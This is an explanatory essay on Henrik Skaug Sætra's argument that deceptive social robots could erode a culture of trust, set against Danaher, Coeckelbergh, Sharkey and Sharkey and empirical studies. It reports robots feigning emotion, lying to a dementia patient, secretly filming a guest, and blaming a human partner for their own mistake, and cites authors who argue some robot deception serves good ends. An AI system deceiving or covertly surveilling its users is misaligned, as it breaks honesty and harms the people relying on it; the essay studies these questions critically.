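# Henrik Skaug Sætra on social robot deception and the culture of trust

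## What Sætra means by deception by robot

Henrik Skaug Sætra is a Norwegian scholar of technology ethics and an associate professor at the University of Oslo's Department of Informatics. He sees a risk that robots will make society colder, as he told Science Norway in *Will society become colder if robots help the sick and elderly?*

In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021), an article in the robotics journal *Paladyn*, Sætra examines how robots may affect honesty. Social robots interact with people socially, for example as companions, carers or tutors, and many of them simulate attention, sympathy or affection. Ethicists had mostly considered the short-term effects of such simulation on the user, and Sætra argues that they had neglected a slower and wider effect. He thinks that if robots repeatedly mislead people, those people may become less trusting in general, and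 human cooperation depends on trust. He sees a risk to the culture of trust, meaning shared norms under which people expect others to be truthful by default and cooperate on that basis. He is mainly concerned with modern Western societies. The article is philosophical and reports no experiment, and Sætra writes that the size of any loss of trust needs empirical study. To make his argument, he must first show that social robots deceive people at all, which depends heavily on how he defines deception.

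### Why people are easy to mislead

Part of the explanation is anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits such as feelings and intentions to things that may lack them. Sætra thinks evolution attuned people to the minds of others but never prepared them to tell a mind from a machine. Even small cues can trigger this tendency. In *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* (2020), he recounts how a Finnish company stuck googly eyes on a library robot, after which people treated it better. He also cites a field experiment in which a poster of eyes led people to pay about three times as much into a shared coffee fund. Neither case proves much about social robots (the first is an anecdote from a business magazine), but designers of social robots use far stronger cues, such as movement, speech and a gaze that follows the user.

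Sætra also relies on the American communication scholar Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. People believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, Levine writes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, and normally they do not even think of doubting it. Levine considers this a sensible habit, since most people are honest most of the time and communication could not function otherwise, but it also lets liars deceive people. Across many experiments, Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection*, people tell lies from truths with just under 54 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In daily life they discover most lies only afterwards, from a confession or other evidence. The experiments in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* gave similar results. People judged 59 to 64 per cent of messages honest, and their accuracy was close to chance.

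Sætra takes the link between this habit and social life from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams called trust a "necessary condition of co-operative activity". He objected to deception because the deceiver both breaks a trust and manipulates the other person.

Of these two weaknesses, anthropomorphism better explains why people warm to a robot. Levine's theory concerns what people believe when someone tells them something. He developed it for communication between humans, and *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) has since applied it to AI. But a robot's lowered head or steady gaze is hardly a statement, and a person who warms to the robot may hold no false belief about it. The truth default matters more as a description of what a society would lose if people stopped taking each other at their word.

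### The definition

Deception, in Sætra's sense, is any action that succeeds in misleading someone, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Unlike some psychologists, Sætra does not count a failed attempt as deception. On his account, a person who tries to mislead and fails has behaved deceptively but has deceived nobody. Inspecting only the robot is therefore not enough to establish deception, because the same sad face may mislead one user and not another.

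He then drops the requirement of intent. Lying does require it, since the most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, is stating something one does not believe so that someone else will believe it. Sætra treats lying as the kind of deception that uses words. For deception in general, he sides with the computer scientists Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), they point to the viceroy butterfly, whose markings lead birds to mistake it for an inedible species, although no one intended this. They also cite doll therapy, in which care homes give some people with dementia ordinary baby dolls made as children's toys. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it,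 and some would give up their own bed for it.

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whom Sharkey and Sharkey answer, take the opposite view. They define deception as the intentional creation of false beliefs, and they see none in the use of Paro, a furry robotic seal for older people, because Paro can comfort a patient without anyone intending her to think it is a real seal. Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the word, since people who use "deception" as an accusation will look for intent, while Sætra uses it for an effect on people whose consequences he wants to trace. Yet intent may matter to those consequences too. A person who finds out that she misread a machine by accident has less reason to grow suspicious than one who finds out that a company set out to fool her. A definition that covers both cases may therefore group together events with quite different consequences for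 trust.

The last element is what the deceived person had reason to expect. Sætra writes that deception is betrayal only where people expected the truth. A theatre audience knows that the actors are pretending. In some markets, a seller who names a price far above the real one betrays nobody, because haggling is the custom and the buyer should know it. These examples are slightly awkward for Sætra. A buyer who knows the custom is not misled either, so by his own first condition no deception has taken place. The examples still show that what people expect depends on the setting. Sætra treats an expectation of honesty as the standard in most peaceful dealings, unless the context gives people reason to expect deceit.

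It is unclear whether social robots supply such a context. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh likens them to a magic show, in which performer and audience create the illusion together. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for spectators who know something about robotics, but think it fits less well for young children or for older people with cognitive limitations. Companion robots are also too new to have many settled customs like those of haggling.

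### Who deceives, if the robot cannot

Sætra holds that, strictly speaking, a robot cannot deceive anyone. It can only be a tool of deception, and he compares it to an elaborate costume that a designer wears at a masquerade. He holds the people who make, sell or deploy the robot responsible for what it does.

He works out the reasons in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action* (2021), using concepts from the seventeenth-century political philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes distinguished an action's author, who owns it, from its actor, who performs it on the author's behalf. Only a natural person can own actions. A machine can at most be an actor, so everything it does must have a human author.

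Sætra argues that the makers of learning machines remain responsible for them even when they cannot predict how the machines will behave. The usual objection is that this unpredictability seems to leave nobody responsible. Sætra replies with a thought experiment in which a man writes a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute, connects it to a loaded gun and points the gun at the street. The gun fires whenever the program picks 1. One day it kills a passer-by, and the man tells the police that he had no idea when it would shoot. Nobody would accept this excuse, because he chose to switch the machine on in that place. Sætra also argues that if unpredictability excused makers, they would gain by building machines that nobody can explain, or by claiming that they had.

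Sætra's example of the gun shows less than he suggests. Its builder cannot know when it will fire but knows that it may kill someone. A firm that builds a companion robot may foresee neither the kind of harm nor when it will happen, and the example does not cover that case. Sætra partly addresses it by proposing that the law combine strict liability with a duty of care in development, and he concedes that developers cannot always be held responsible for what third parties do to a machine after its sale.

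Sætra's definition of deception leaves out intent, so whether deception occurred depends on the person deceived. Blame is a separate question that depends on how the makers behaved. Beckers notes in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that moral responsibility is commonly taken to require that someone caused the outcome and was in some way aware of its possible moral consequences. Negligence replaces awareness with a weaker condition, that the person should have known. Sætra writes that carelessness and recklessness can justify liability despite good intentions, and in the article on trust he says that there is no excuse for causing deception "intentionally, or neglectfully". Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of a robot pet whose makers may want only to amuse and educate a child, but should have foreseen that the child would take it for a living animal.

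On this reading, some deception is nobody's fault. If an owner grows fond of a plain robot vacuum cleaner, its maker may not have been negligent. But Sætra also holds makers responsible when they cannot know what a machine will do, because they chose to build it that way. This stricter standard is closer to liability without fault than to negligence, and he uses both without saying which should apply to unintended deception.

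Public opinion partly supports him. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study in which almost 500 people rated and justified different types of robot deception. When they found a deception unacceptable, they usually blamed third parties such as the developers. But Sætra cites another study, in which AI experts assigned part of the responsibility to the machines. He answers that people also get angry at a door when they stub a toe on it, though the door is not to blame.

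### Full and partial deception

Sætra defines deception by its effect on the person, so he also classifies it by that effect. Danaher, the philosopher he argues with most, classifies it by what the robot's signal is about. Sætra introduced his distinction before the 2021 article, in *First, They Came for the Old and Demented* (2020), which he had circulated as a manuscript in 2019. There he attacks the idea that care homes should use any device that raises patients' reported happiness.

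Full deception occurs when a person believes, both consciously and subconsciously, that a robot is not a robot. Reporters at a care home filmed an old man who was convinced that the robot seal Paro was a live animal. When a reporter suggested that it was not real, he comforted the seal. Sætra says that Paro had passed this man's personal Turing test, which a machine passes by fooling a human into thinking it is not a machine. Small children are also easy to deceive fully, but they will probably find out when they grow up.

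Partial deception occurs when a person knows that a robot is a machine but cannot help responding to it as if it were alive. Adult owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, worry about its well-being. Others hesitate to hurt a robot, or grieve when it breaks, even though they would say that it feels nothing. Sætra does not count a child playing with a doll as deceived, because the child projects a character onto an object. He speaks of deception only when people treat the machine as a subject with a will of its own.

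Sætra has changed his view of how voluntary partial deception is. In his 2019 manuscript, he counted the "willing suspension of disbelief", a reader's or spectator's agreement to go along with a fiction, as partial deception and thought it mattered little whether the person was willing. By 2021 he stressed that subconscious responses are by definition not voluntary, so partial deception cannot simply be self-deception. The later view supports his argument better because it rules out the objection that users are only playing along.

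It is harder to say what a partially deceived person is misled about. Sharkey and Sharkey do not require intent for deception, but they still speak of false beliefs, and the Aibo owner who worries about her robot while knowing it is a machine may have none. Sætra compares her reaction to the effect of the poster's eyes on the coffee drinkers, but few people would say that the poster deceived them. He could answer that a subconscious response contains something like a false belief, or that setting off a social reaction with empty signals is misleading enough to count as deception. His texts are consistent with either answer. The question matters for him because partial deception is the form that interests him most and the one that most healthy adults are likely to experience.

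### Parasites and sycophants

*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* appeared in March 2020 in a journal of cultural psychology. Sætra calls social robots parasitic because they exploit mechanisms that evolved for interaction between living beings. He imagines a robot programmed to lose something and then act as if it were searching for it. A small child would probably help, as children help people without being asked. The child would be trying to share a goal with a mind, although the robot has only code. Sætra asks what happens to people's ability to read each other if they get more and more of their practice with robots.

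"Sycophantic" refers to motive. A sycophant acts to win favour rather than from real inclination, and a robot's friendliness likewise comes from no desire of its own, because the designer chose it to produce a certain response. On Sætra's own account of responsibility, both words therefore describe the designers' choices more than the machine. He explicitly left the ethics of producers aside in 2020, but criticised the producers a year later. He also allows that a robot may exploit human sociability for ends that people accept, such as helping a child to learn.

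In the 2020 article, Sætra followed Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two American critics of the AI of those years. He wrote that computers were good at narrow tasks, could not understand anything and were nowhere near general intelligence. He allowed that full deception by a robot might seem far-fetched, except with babies, children and people with dementia, although he already thought that chatbots could convince people of sound mind that they were not machines. General-purpose language models have since made his description of AI as narrow outdated. This hardly weakens his argument, because he held that a machine's lack of understanding hardly limits its power to deceive, and he expected more people to become open to full deception as robots improved.

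## The dispute over simulated emotion

If a robot looks sad when it delivers bad news, Sætra counts this as deception if the sad face misleads the person who sees it. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher argues that simulated feeling is usually not deception, and that people should worry more about robots that hide what they can do. If Danaher is right, Sætra loses many of his central examples, because he is mainly concerned with simulated attention, sympathy and affection.

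### Danaher's three types

On Danaher's definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal (speech, behaviour or appearance) that violates the expectations people attach to signals of that kind, most often because it is false or misleading. The violation must also serve an ulterior end, either the robot's or that of someone behind it. This last condition leads him to ask whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him.

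Danaher defines deception by its purpose, and Sætra by whether somebody is actually misled. If a maker tries to fool a sceptical owner and fails, the robot has deceived by Danaher's definition but not by Sætra's. If an owner misreads a plain machine by accident, the machine has deceived only by Sætra's definition.

Danaher sorts deceptive signals by what they are about. External state deception concerns the outside world, as when a diagnostic robot misleads patients about their health to sell them unnecessary treatment. He thinks the same rules apply here as for human liars. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, while in hidden state deception it conceals one that it has. He takes his example of concealment from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and colleagues, who describe a robot that turns its eyes away from its user while a hidden camera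 keeps recording.

Critics had often treated faking and concealment as one problem, "dishonest anthropomorphism". Danaher separates them because each can occur without the other. A robot that looks away while filming hides a capacity, but it fakes none if its eyes can see. A robot that seems to look at its user but cannot see anything is only faking a capacity.

### Ethical behaviourism and betrayal

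Danaher defends simulated feeling with ethical behaviourism, the view that a robot's outward behaviour, if consistent and complete, is enough to justify treating its apparent states as genuine for ethical purposes. He is arguing against the American scholar Sherry Turkle, who wrote that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

He treats behaviour as evidence of feelings without claiming that feelings are nothing but behaviour, and he takes no position on what minds are. He writes that he knows his love for his partner directly, but she can judge it only by how he acts. He also doesn't think other evidence should override behaviour. He sees no reason to judge a whimpering robot differently from a whimpering dog just because the robot isn't made of flesh. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue but still behave much like anyone else, and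 nobody treats their feelings as less genuine. In doubtful cases, he would rather extend moral concern to too many beings than too few.

Danaher's view does not require believing every signal. Painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see. An observer should check whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe what they are wearing. Danaher calls the richness of such behaviour completeness. He also tests for consistency. A robot that shows affection on some occasions and acts against its user's interests on others may be a false friend. If a robot shows some affection but not the full range of human care, he considers the robot unsophisticated but does not consider its affection false.

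Danaher is much stricter about hidden states. He accepts that concealment may be permissible if it serves a greater good, but he finds it hard to see one when a company mines its customers' behaviour for marketing. He wants special protections against concealment by social robots, because it is often a betrayal. He takes his concept of betrayal from the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a sale, from thick ones, such as family and friendship. In thick relations, shared history and a sense of belonging bind people and create duties of loyalty, and betrayal undoes the bond. Danaher argues that a companion robot can enter a thick relation, because companies sell it for that role and because it shares its user's life. In his view, the robot then owes loyalty to its user, so a manufacturer cannot excuse secret recording by claiming that the robot was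 loyal to the company.

Danaher's two conclusions therefore depend on each other. If a robot's friendliness were fake, there would be no close relation to betray, and it would be hard to explain why secret recording by a companion robot is worse than secret recording by a phone. Danaher acknowledges this as an irony of his position. Sætra thinks betrayal requires only that a person expected the truth, not that a close relation exists, so he can call both faking and concealment betrayal.

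### "If not A, then B"

Sætra objects that the two categories are harder to separate than Danaher hopes. A robot that signals a trait it lacks also conceals what it is, a problem Sætra calls "If not A, then B". Superficial state deception would then always involve the concealment that Danaher condemns. In Sætra's examples, a robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, one that holds its chin and seems to ponder a question conceals that it could answer at once, and one that fakes pain conceals its physical nature and its immunity to pain.

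The empathy case does not fit Danaher's definition, because hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot has, and a robot without empathy lacks one. Sætra could call the lack itself a state, but that would change the definition so that every missing capacity counted as a hidden state. Danaher's robot with sightless eyes, for example, would count as hiding its blindness. Sætra would have a better argument if he said that the sad face hides what drives the robot, such as a program meant to keep the user talking. That program would be a hidden state in Danaher's sense, but a robot can display a sad face without having such a program.

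The case of the robot that pretends to ponder is stronger, because fast computation is a real capacity and the pause hides it. Faked pain is an intermediate case. Immunity to pain is just the inability to feel it, but a robot that pretends to be hurt may also hide that it can keep working. These cases show that faking and concealment sometimes coincide, as Danaher acknowledges when he writes that a robot can use a superficial signal to conceal something else. Not all concealment is serious, however. A machine that waits two seconds to put its user at ease hides its speed but hardly works against the user's interests.

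Sætra's main claim can hold even if the objection to Danaher's typology fails. By his definition, a sad face that misleads someone is deception whether or not it also hides anything. He adds that people necessarily infer hidden states from visible ones. He argues that if robots exploit human signals such as facial expressions, those signals lose value, and responding to them in the usual way may become harmful. This argument does not depend on how many types of deception there are, but it does require that the sad face misleads, which ethical behaviourism disputes.

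Sætra does little to refute ethical behaviourism. He mostly shifts attention from the deceiver to the deceived. He accuses Danaher of looking only at the deceiver, which is not quite fair, since Danaher's definition refers to what people expect and his account of betrayal refers to what the user loses. But the shift does expose a weakness in Danaher's view. Danaher wants people to check a doubtful signal against further behaviour, though he admits that they may jump to conclusions and that malicious actors may exploit this. Small children and people with dementia can hardly make such a check, and adults react subconsciously before they can make one.

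### Whether behaviour is enough

Other philosophers have criticised the theory directly. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that its strongest version requires us to look for the best explanation of a robot's behaviour, and so to consider more than the behaviour itself. Smids was writing about robots' moral status, but the argument also applies to simulated emotion. Pain is usually the best explanation of a dog's whimper, while the best explanation of a robot's may be that a programmer wanted to win sympathy.

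Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, goes further and argues that a theory limited to behaviour can never identify superficial state deception, because someone must decide which behaviour counts, and how much of it, before calling it consistent or complete. Musiał imagines a person who behaves lovingly in every way but refuses to marry, so the partner thinks the love is false. If they do marry, the partner believes in the love even though the loving behaviour becomes less consistent. If they part, a new partner may accept the same conduct, including the refusal to marry, as genuine.

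The example shows that people interpret the same conduct differently, but not that every interpretation is correct, and Musiał allows that only one may be. His stronger point is that behaviour alone cannot determine which behaviour matters. He would admit all relevant evidence, including the designers' intentions and the robot's construction. This helps Sætra, because the best reason to think a robot's sad face expresses no real sadness usually lies in how its makers built it. But Musiał leaves open which evidence is relevant and which interpretation is best, so his test does not establish that any particular robot deceives. According to Musiał, Danaher has since accepted inference to the best explanation as one legitimate method and agreed that what goes on inside a robot matters, but still maintains that behaviour is sufficient evidence of it.

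### Useful lies

Some roboticists and ethicists accept that robots deceive but argue that this can do good. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues, whom Sætra quotes, suggest that a deceptive robot may be better at getting a patient with Alzheimer's disease to accept proper treatment. They think deception is most warranted when the two parties are most dependent on each other and most in conflict.

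Danaher describes a more general theory by the robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell. In their view, every conversation has standing norms, usually including truthfulness, and a speaker deceives by violating them for an ulterior motive. A speaker can do this without lying, for instance by distracting the listener with an irrelevant truth. Tact need not count as deception, since someone who says a friend's poem must have taken a lot of work stays within the norms of such conversations. Isaac and Bridewell conclude that to fit into human society, robots will need some ability to deceive, which they may use for a greater good.

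Sætra does not want to eliminate all robot deception, and he concedes many of its benefits. He cites experiments in which machines that hid their nature from human opponents achieved more cooperation in prisoner's dilemma games, where each player is tempted to exploit the other. In another experiment, a robot that cheated at a game engaged people more. But he argues that even white lies do some harm. If someone always praises a partner's clothes, both of them know the praise is automatic. The partner may still trust that person in general, but can no longer trust their opinion of clothes.

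Sætra does not discuss Isaac and Bridewell, but this example resembles theirs of the poem, and it suggests that tact can do harm too. His answer works less well against Arkin, because a patient with Alzheimer's disease may never discover the lie, or may forget it. Her family and carers are more likely to change their attitude, since they know that the robot says whatever its makers think useful.

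### Performances and cues

Coeckelbergh would rather drop the word "deception". In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2011), he splits the accusation into three claims: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He doubts all three, arguing, for instance, that robots have no intentions and that people happily engage with artificial emotions in films. He wants emotional responses to be appropriate to their setting rather than authentic. For now, though, he advises designers who want people's trust to avoid provoking the accusation.

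Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, builds on his comparison of social robots to a magic show and argues that designers and users share responsibility for the performance. On his view, the ethical question is which performances are good, and for whom. He suggests that people may want a robot to mow the lawn but not to act as a friend, or may accept robot friendship for adults but not for young children.

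Sætra agrees with some of this, including that appropriate relationships are a more useful topic than authenticity. But a user whose reactions are involuntary is hardly a full partner in the performance, and Sætra holds the robots' makers responsible. Describing deception as performance also doesn't answer his main question. Coeckelbergh wants to judge performances by their consequences, including unintended ones for society as a whole, and a loss of trust would be one of these.

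Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, raise a harder problem for partial deception, where the person knows that the robot is a machine. They see emotional expression as a way for two agents to coordinate, rather than mainly as a report on an inner state. A robot's expression triggers a feeling in the person, whose response triggers another expression from the robot, and neither needs a theory of the other's mind. They compare this with ordinary talk about tools. A friend who lends someone a jigsaw and calls it "a bit temperamental" is telling the borrower to take care, and does not believe that the saw has moods. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, likewise traces anthropomorphism to interaction rather than belief, since adults anthropomorphise things they know have no mental life.

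Damiano and Dumouchel also argue that a blanket charge of fakery does not separate good projects from bad ones. The charge applies both to a robot that helps autistic children develop social skills and to a sex robot with a "rape option", although the sex robot is wrong for other reasons.

If people can react emotionally to robots without believing anything false, those described as partially deceived may not be deceived at all, and "manipulated" may be a better word. Sætra does not address this argument. But Williams objected to deception partly because it manipulates people, so there would still be a moral objection even if these people were not deceived.

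A simpler objection is that people merely anthropomorphise. Viewers of a 1940s film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel saw characters in moving geometric shapes, and nobody calls that deception. Sætra replies that makers cannot excuse themselves by pointing to other things that mislead people. A distinction in a recent conceptual paper, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), helps his case. The paper calls anthropomorphism "aligned" when designers prompt it with humanlike features and "emergent" when it arises without being designed for. It cites studies in which people attributed more mental capacities and emotions to robots that looked more human. The objection therefore has some force for a robot vacuum cleaner, but much less for a companion robot whose designers chose its face and gaze for their effect.

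### Judging deception by its harm

Sharkey and Sharkey, on whom Sætra builds, avoid many of these disputes because they judge robot deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, regardless of intent. They consider some illusions harmless fun, but don't think good intentions excuse harmful ones. Sorell and Draper, by contrast, think robot deception is wrong only when it manipulates people in the deceiver's interest.

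They describe two kinds of risk. The first is that people who believe a robot cares for them may neglect human relationships or confide secrets that a company can exploit. Relatives may also visit an older person less because they think the robot meets her needs. The second is that people may overrate a robot's understanding and give it work beyond its abilities. A robot minding a child, for example, might not see the difference between the child picking up scissors for a craft project and poking them into a toaster.

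Sharkey and Sharkey admit that the evidence on small children is indirect, because it would be unethical to leave babies with robots as an experiment. They turn instead to children in Romanian orphanages and to Harry Harlow's infant monkeys, which grew up with artificial mothers of wire or cloth. Both cases show how losing a carer harms the young, but not that a false belief about a robot would do similar damage. Still, Sætra can use their approach to criticise simulated affection without proving bad intent or settling what feelings are. He adds another harm, a loss of trust that may affect people who never used the robot.

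### What the public thinks

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested public reactions to Danaher's three types of robot deception. They recruited 507 people online, gave each person one of three short stories, and kept 498 after screening the answers. In the external state story, a robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In the hidden state story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental films a guest without his knowledge. In the superficial state story, a shop robot complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, and a worried colleague tells it to stop and asks another worker to help instead. Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

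| | External state: lie to Maria | Hidden state: secret filming | Superficial state: feigned soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean approval | +22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Mean deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Named nobody but the robot as deceptive | 79% | 20% | 75% |

These results partly support both sides. Participants judged hidden state deception the worst, as Danaher does. But they also disapproved of the feigned soreness and found it about as deceptive as an outright lie, which fits Sætra's view better. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure whether simulated feeling is deceptive, since scholars disagree about it so much, but they found no such difference.

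However, each type of deception appeared in only one story, so the ratings may reflect the plot as much as the type. When the robot feigned soreness, another worker had to carry a couch. The robot was also hiding that it could keep lifting, so this may be one of the cases where faking is also concealment. The secret filming took place in a rented house, where the guest had no close relationship with the robot, so the strong disapproval is poor evidence for Danaher's claim about betrayal. Participants also only read about the robots, and the researchers call for studies of live and repeated encounters.

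On responsibility, the study supports Sætra less than press coverage suggests. The researchers asked whether anyone else in the story had engaged in deception, which is not quite the same as asking who was to blame. In the filming story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the property, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the story of the sore robot, three quarters of participants named only the robot, although Sætra regards a robot as merely a tool of human deception. Participants named a human mainly where the story suggested someone who could use the recording.

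Better surveys would still not settle the ethical question, because they describe the attitudes people have rather than those they ought to have. Danaher makes this point about earlier research in which people held robots to a more utilitarian standard than humans. Many participants defended the lie to Maria because it spared her feelings or prevented harm, and they may well be right about her. But they were judging a single lie to a patient, whereas Sætra is concerned with what happens to a society in which such deception becomes routine.

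## How robot deception could reduce trust between people

Sætra describes two mechanisms by which routine deception by robots could gradually reduce trust. Individuals who are betrayed may learn to trust less, and the culture and even the biology of groups may change. Both mechanisms require an explanation of why someone misled by a robot would then trust other people less.

### Learning to trust less

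The individual mechanism requires only that people learn from experience. Someone whose trust is betrayed will be less ready to trust again, and if this happens to enough people, the level of trust in their culture falls. Sætra thinks this could happen within a generation. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, he adds that strong biological mechanisms make a breach of trust hard to forget.

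Sætra's model is tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton made the strategy famous and showed that it could account for the evolution of cooperation. Sætra notes that it often requires a high degree of transparency, because players can't punish a betrayal they don't see.

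Tit for tat doesn't adequately support Sætra's claim that robot deception could reduce trust between people. A player using this strategy punishes only the partner who cheated, and forgives that partner as soon as it cooperates again. A person who treated robots this way would stop trusting a deceptive robot, perhaps until an update fixed it, but would trust other people as much as before.

The mechanism also requires someone to notice the deception. An adult who is only partially deceived already knows that her robot dog is a machine, so she has no betrayal to discover and learn from. This is awkward for Sætra, who focuses on partial deception. A patient with dementia who takes a robot seal for a live one may never find out. The mechanism better fits cases where someone discovers a hidden fact, as when an owner finds out that her companion robot has been recording her.

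### Cultural change and natural selection

The group mechanism combines two processes, a cultural one and a much slower one. Churchland writes that when established institutions become unreliable or corrupt, people withdraw their trust and start to suspect strangers, acquaintances and even relatives. Sætra stresses that this distrust can spread beyond whatever corrupted the institutions. He concludes that dealings with robots "will have spillover effects" on dealings between humans, meaning that people will carry distrust learned from robots into their dealings with each other.

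The conclusion that robot deception would reduce trust between people is too hasty. Courts and banks support dealings between strangers, so when they fail, people have a reason to be wary of one another. A misleading toy or companion robot plays no such role. Sætra expects cultural change on the condition that robots make institutionalised cooperation unreliable. This is easier to imagine in a care home or a school, where the robot acts for an institution that people depend on.

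Robot deception could also reduce trust through selection, which Sætra expects to take much longer than individual learning. Robots that exploit social responses have the least power over people who respond weakly to social cues. If such people do better as a result, their traits may spread, and people in general may become less trusting. Sætra says this could happen even if nobody is aware of the deception, so partial deception would be enough.

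Sætra does not clearly separate genetic from cultural selection. Genetic selection would require weak responsiveness to social cues to be partly heritable, and people with this trait would have to raise more children over many generations. Losing money or privacy to a robot does not obviously affect how many children someone has, and robot designs will change many times within one human generation. People who read faces poorly are also at a disadvantage when dealing with other humans, which would favour the opposite trait. Cultural selection could work faster, because people imitate successful neighbours and parents teach their children habits that seem to work. It doesn't require awareness either, since people can copy a wary neighbour without knowing what her wariness protected her from.

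### Imitated signals

Sætra argues against Danaher that human signals lose value when robots exploit them. This implies a third way robot deception could reduce trust between people, though Sætra does not list it among his mechanisms. Eye contact increases trust between humans, and facial expressions affect how trustworthy a person seems. People who are hiding something may also reveal it through involuntary cues, which psychologists call leakage. Designers can leave such cues out of a robot or add false ones. Sætra imagines a poker-playing robot whose behaviour suggests that it is bluffing when it isn't.

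A friendly gaze is evidence of good intentions only if well-meaning partners show it more often than ill-meaning ones. If every companion robot has the same friendly gaze, whatever its maker wants from the user, the gaze is no evidence of the maker's intentions. A person who spends much of her time with such robots may gradually learn that a friendly gaze predicts little, or she may not notice and keep responding to it, to her detriment. Either can happen without a dramatic betrayal. But a friend's gaze is still as informative as before, so the robots weaken the signal only for someone who does not distinguish between robots and friends.

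### When distrust spreads

A constructed example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose a person gains 3 when her partner honours her trust, loses 2 when her partner betrays it, and gets 0 if she does not trust. If *p* is the probability of betrayal, her average gain from trusting is 3(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 3 − 5*p*. Trusting is therefore better than not trusting only if the probability of betrayal is below 60 per cent. Suppose also that humans betray her 10 per cent of the time and robots 90 per cent, and that 70 per cent of her encounters are with robots.

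If she pools her encounters with robots and humans, she faces betrayal 66 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). She would lose an average of 0.3 per encounter by trusting, so she stops trusting everyone. If she tells the two groups apart, she refuses the robots and still gains an average of 2.5 from trusting a human. The humans are equally honest in both cases. When she pools her encounters, she also stops collecting evidence about humans, so her mistake may last.

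The numbers are invented, and the rate of betrayal by robots is deliberately high. The example shows that even very deceptive robots reduce trust between people only if people generalise from robots to humans. People already limit their distrust to particular settings. For example, a buyer in Sætra's haggling market can doubt the sellers' claims and still trust his brother.

Sætra writes mainly about modern western societies, but he adds in a footnote that his analysis will apply more widely if the tendencies he describes are general human ones. He also notes that levels of trust and deception vary considerably between cultures. A society whose members trust strangers by default has more trust to lose from spillover, while people who are used to trusting in some settings and not in others may be better at keeping their experience with robots from affecting their trust in people.

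Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, gives a reason to expect such separation. She describes a social robot as a product with a fictional character laid over it. An owner may call her robot seal Snowy and treat it as a friend, but on brief reflection she knows that its behaviour expresses no attitude, and people can switch between these views. Sweeney argues that trust in the character should therefore rest on a separate judgement that the product is reliable. If the owner reads that these seals record private conversations, which are then sold to a marketing company, she should reconsider her trust in Snowy, even though Snowy behaves exactly as before.

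Sweeney writes that people's outward behaviour generally matches what they believe and intend, and that trust between humans would be impossible otherwise. Someone who keeps this difference between humans and robots in mind has little reason to judge people by what robots do. But small children and people with dementia may be unable to switch views, and Sweeney's account is partly advice about how people ought to trust. Sætra's argument also gains some support from his view that humans are responsible for everything a robot does. An owner who accepts this view and discovers a deception has learned that people deceived her, so she has good reason to distrust the manufacturer, and perhaps other companies, though still not her friends.

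### Lies that build trust

Deception does not always reduce trust. Sætra cites Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer, who found that prosocial lies, told to benefit another person, can increase trust and cooperation in certain games. He responds that even white lies reduce trust in particular areas. For example, someone whose partner always praises their outfit may stop trusting the partner's opinion of clothes.

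The two claims are compatible, because Levine and Schweitzer distinguish two kinds of trust. Benevolence-based trust depends on the other person's goodwill, and integrity-based trust depends on their honesty and other principles. In their research, prosocial lies tended to increase benevolence-based trust and reduce integrity-based trust, so the partner who praises the outfit may seem both kinder and less reliable.

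It is unclear whether this benefit extends to robots. On Danaher's view, a robot that consistently acts as if it had goodwill probably has it, so a kind lie could strengthen trust in the robot. Sætra sees the robot as a human instrument, so any goodwill must belong to the people behind it. Users who come to share his view will ask what the company gains from the kindness, and they may then see a lie they had thought generous as marketing.

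### Experiments on trust in robots

Most experiments measure trust in the robot that did the deceiving. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (2025) reviewed 16 studies with 2,663 participants, 1,565 of them in a single study. The results were mixed, and the reviewers did not attempt a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different outcomes. In one study of 14 adults, participants gave a robot fewer tokens in a trust game after it denied its mistake and blamed its human partner. In a driving simulation, trust fell after people learned that a robot had lied to them about police on the road, whatever apology it gave. But in a game with 24 students, trust rose when the robot behaved honestly after a deceptive phase. In several studies, deception also made the robot more engaging or entertaining.

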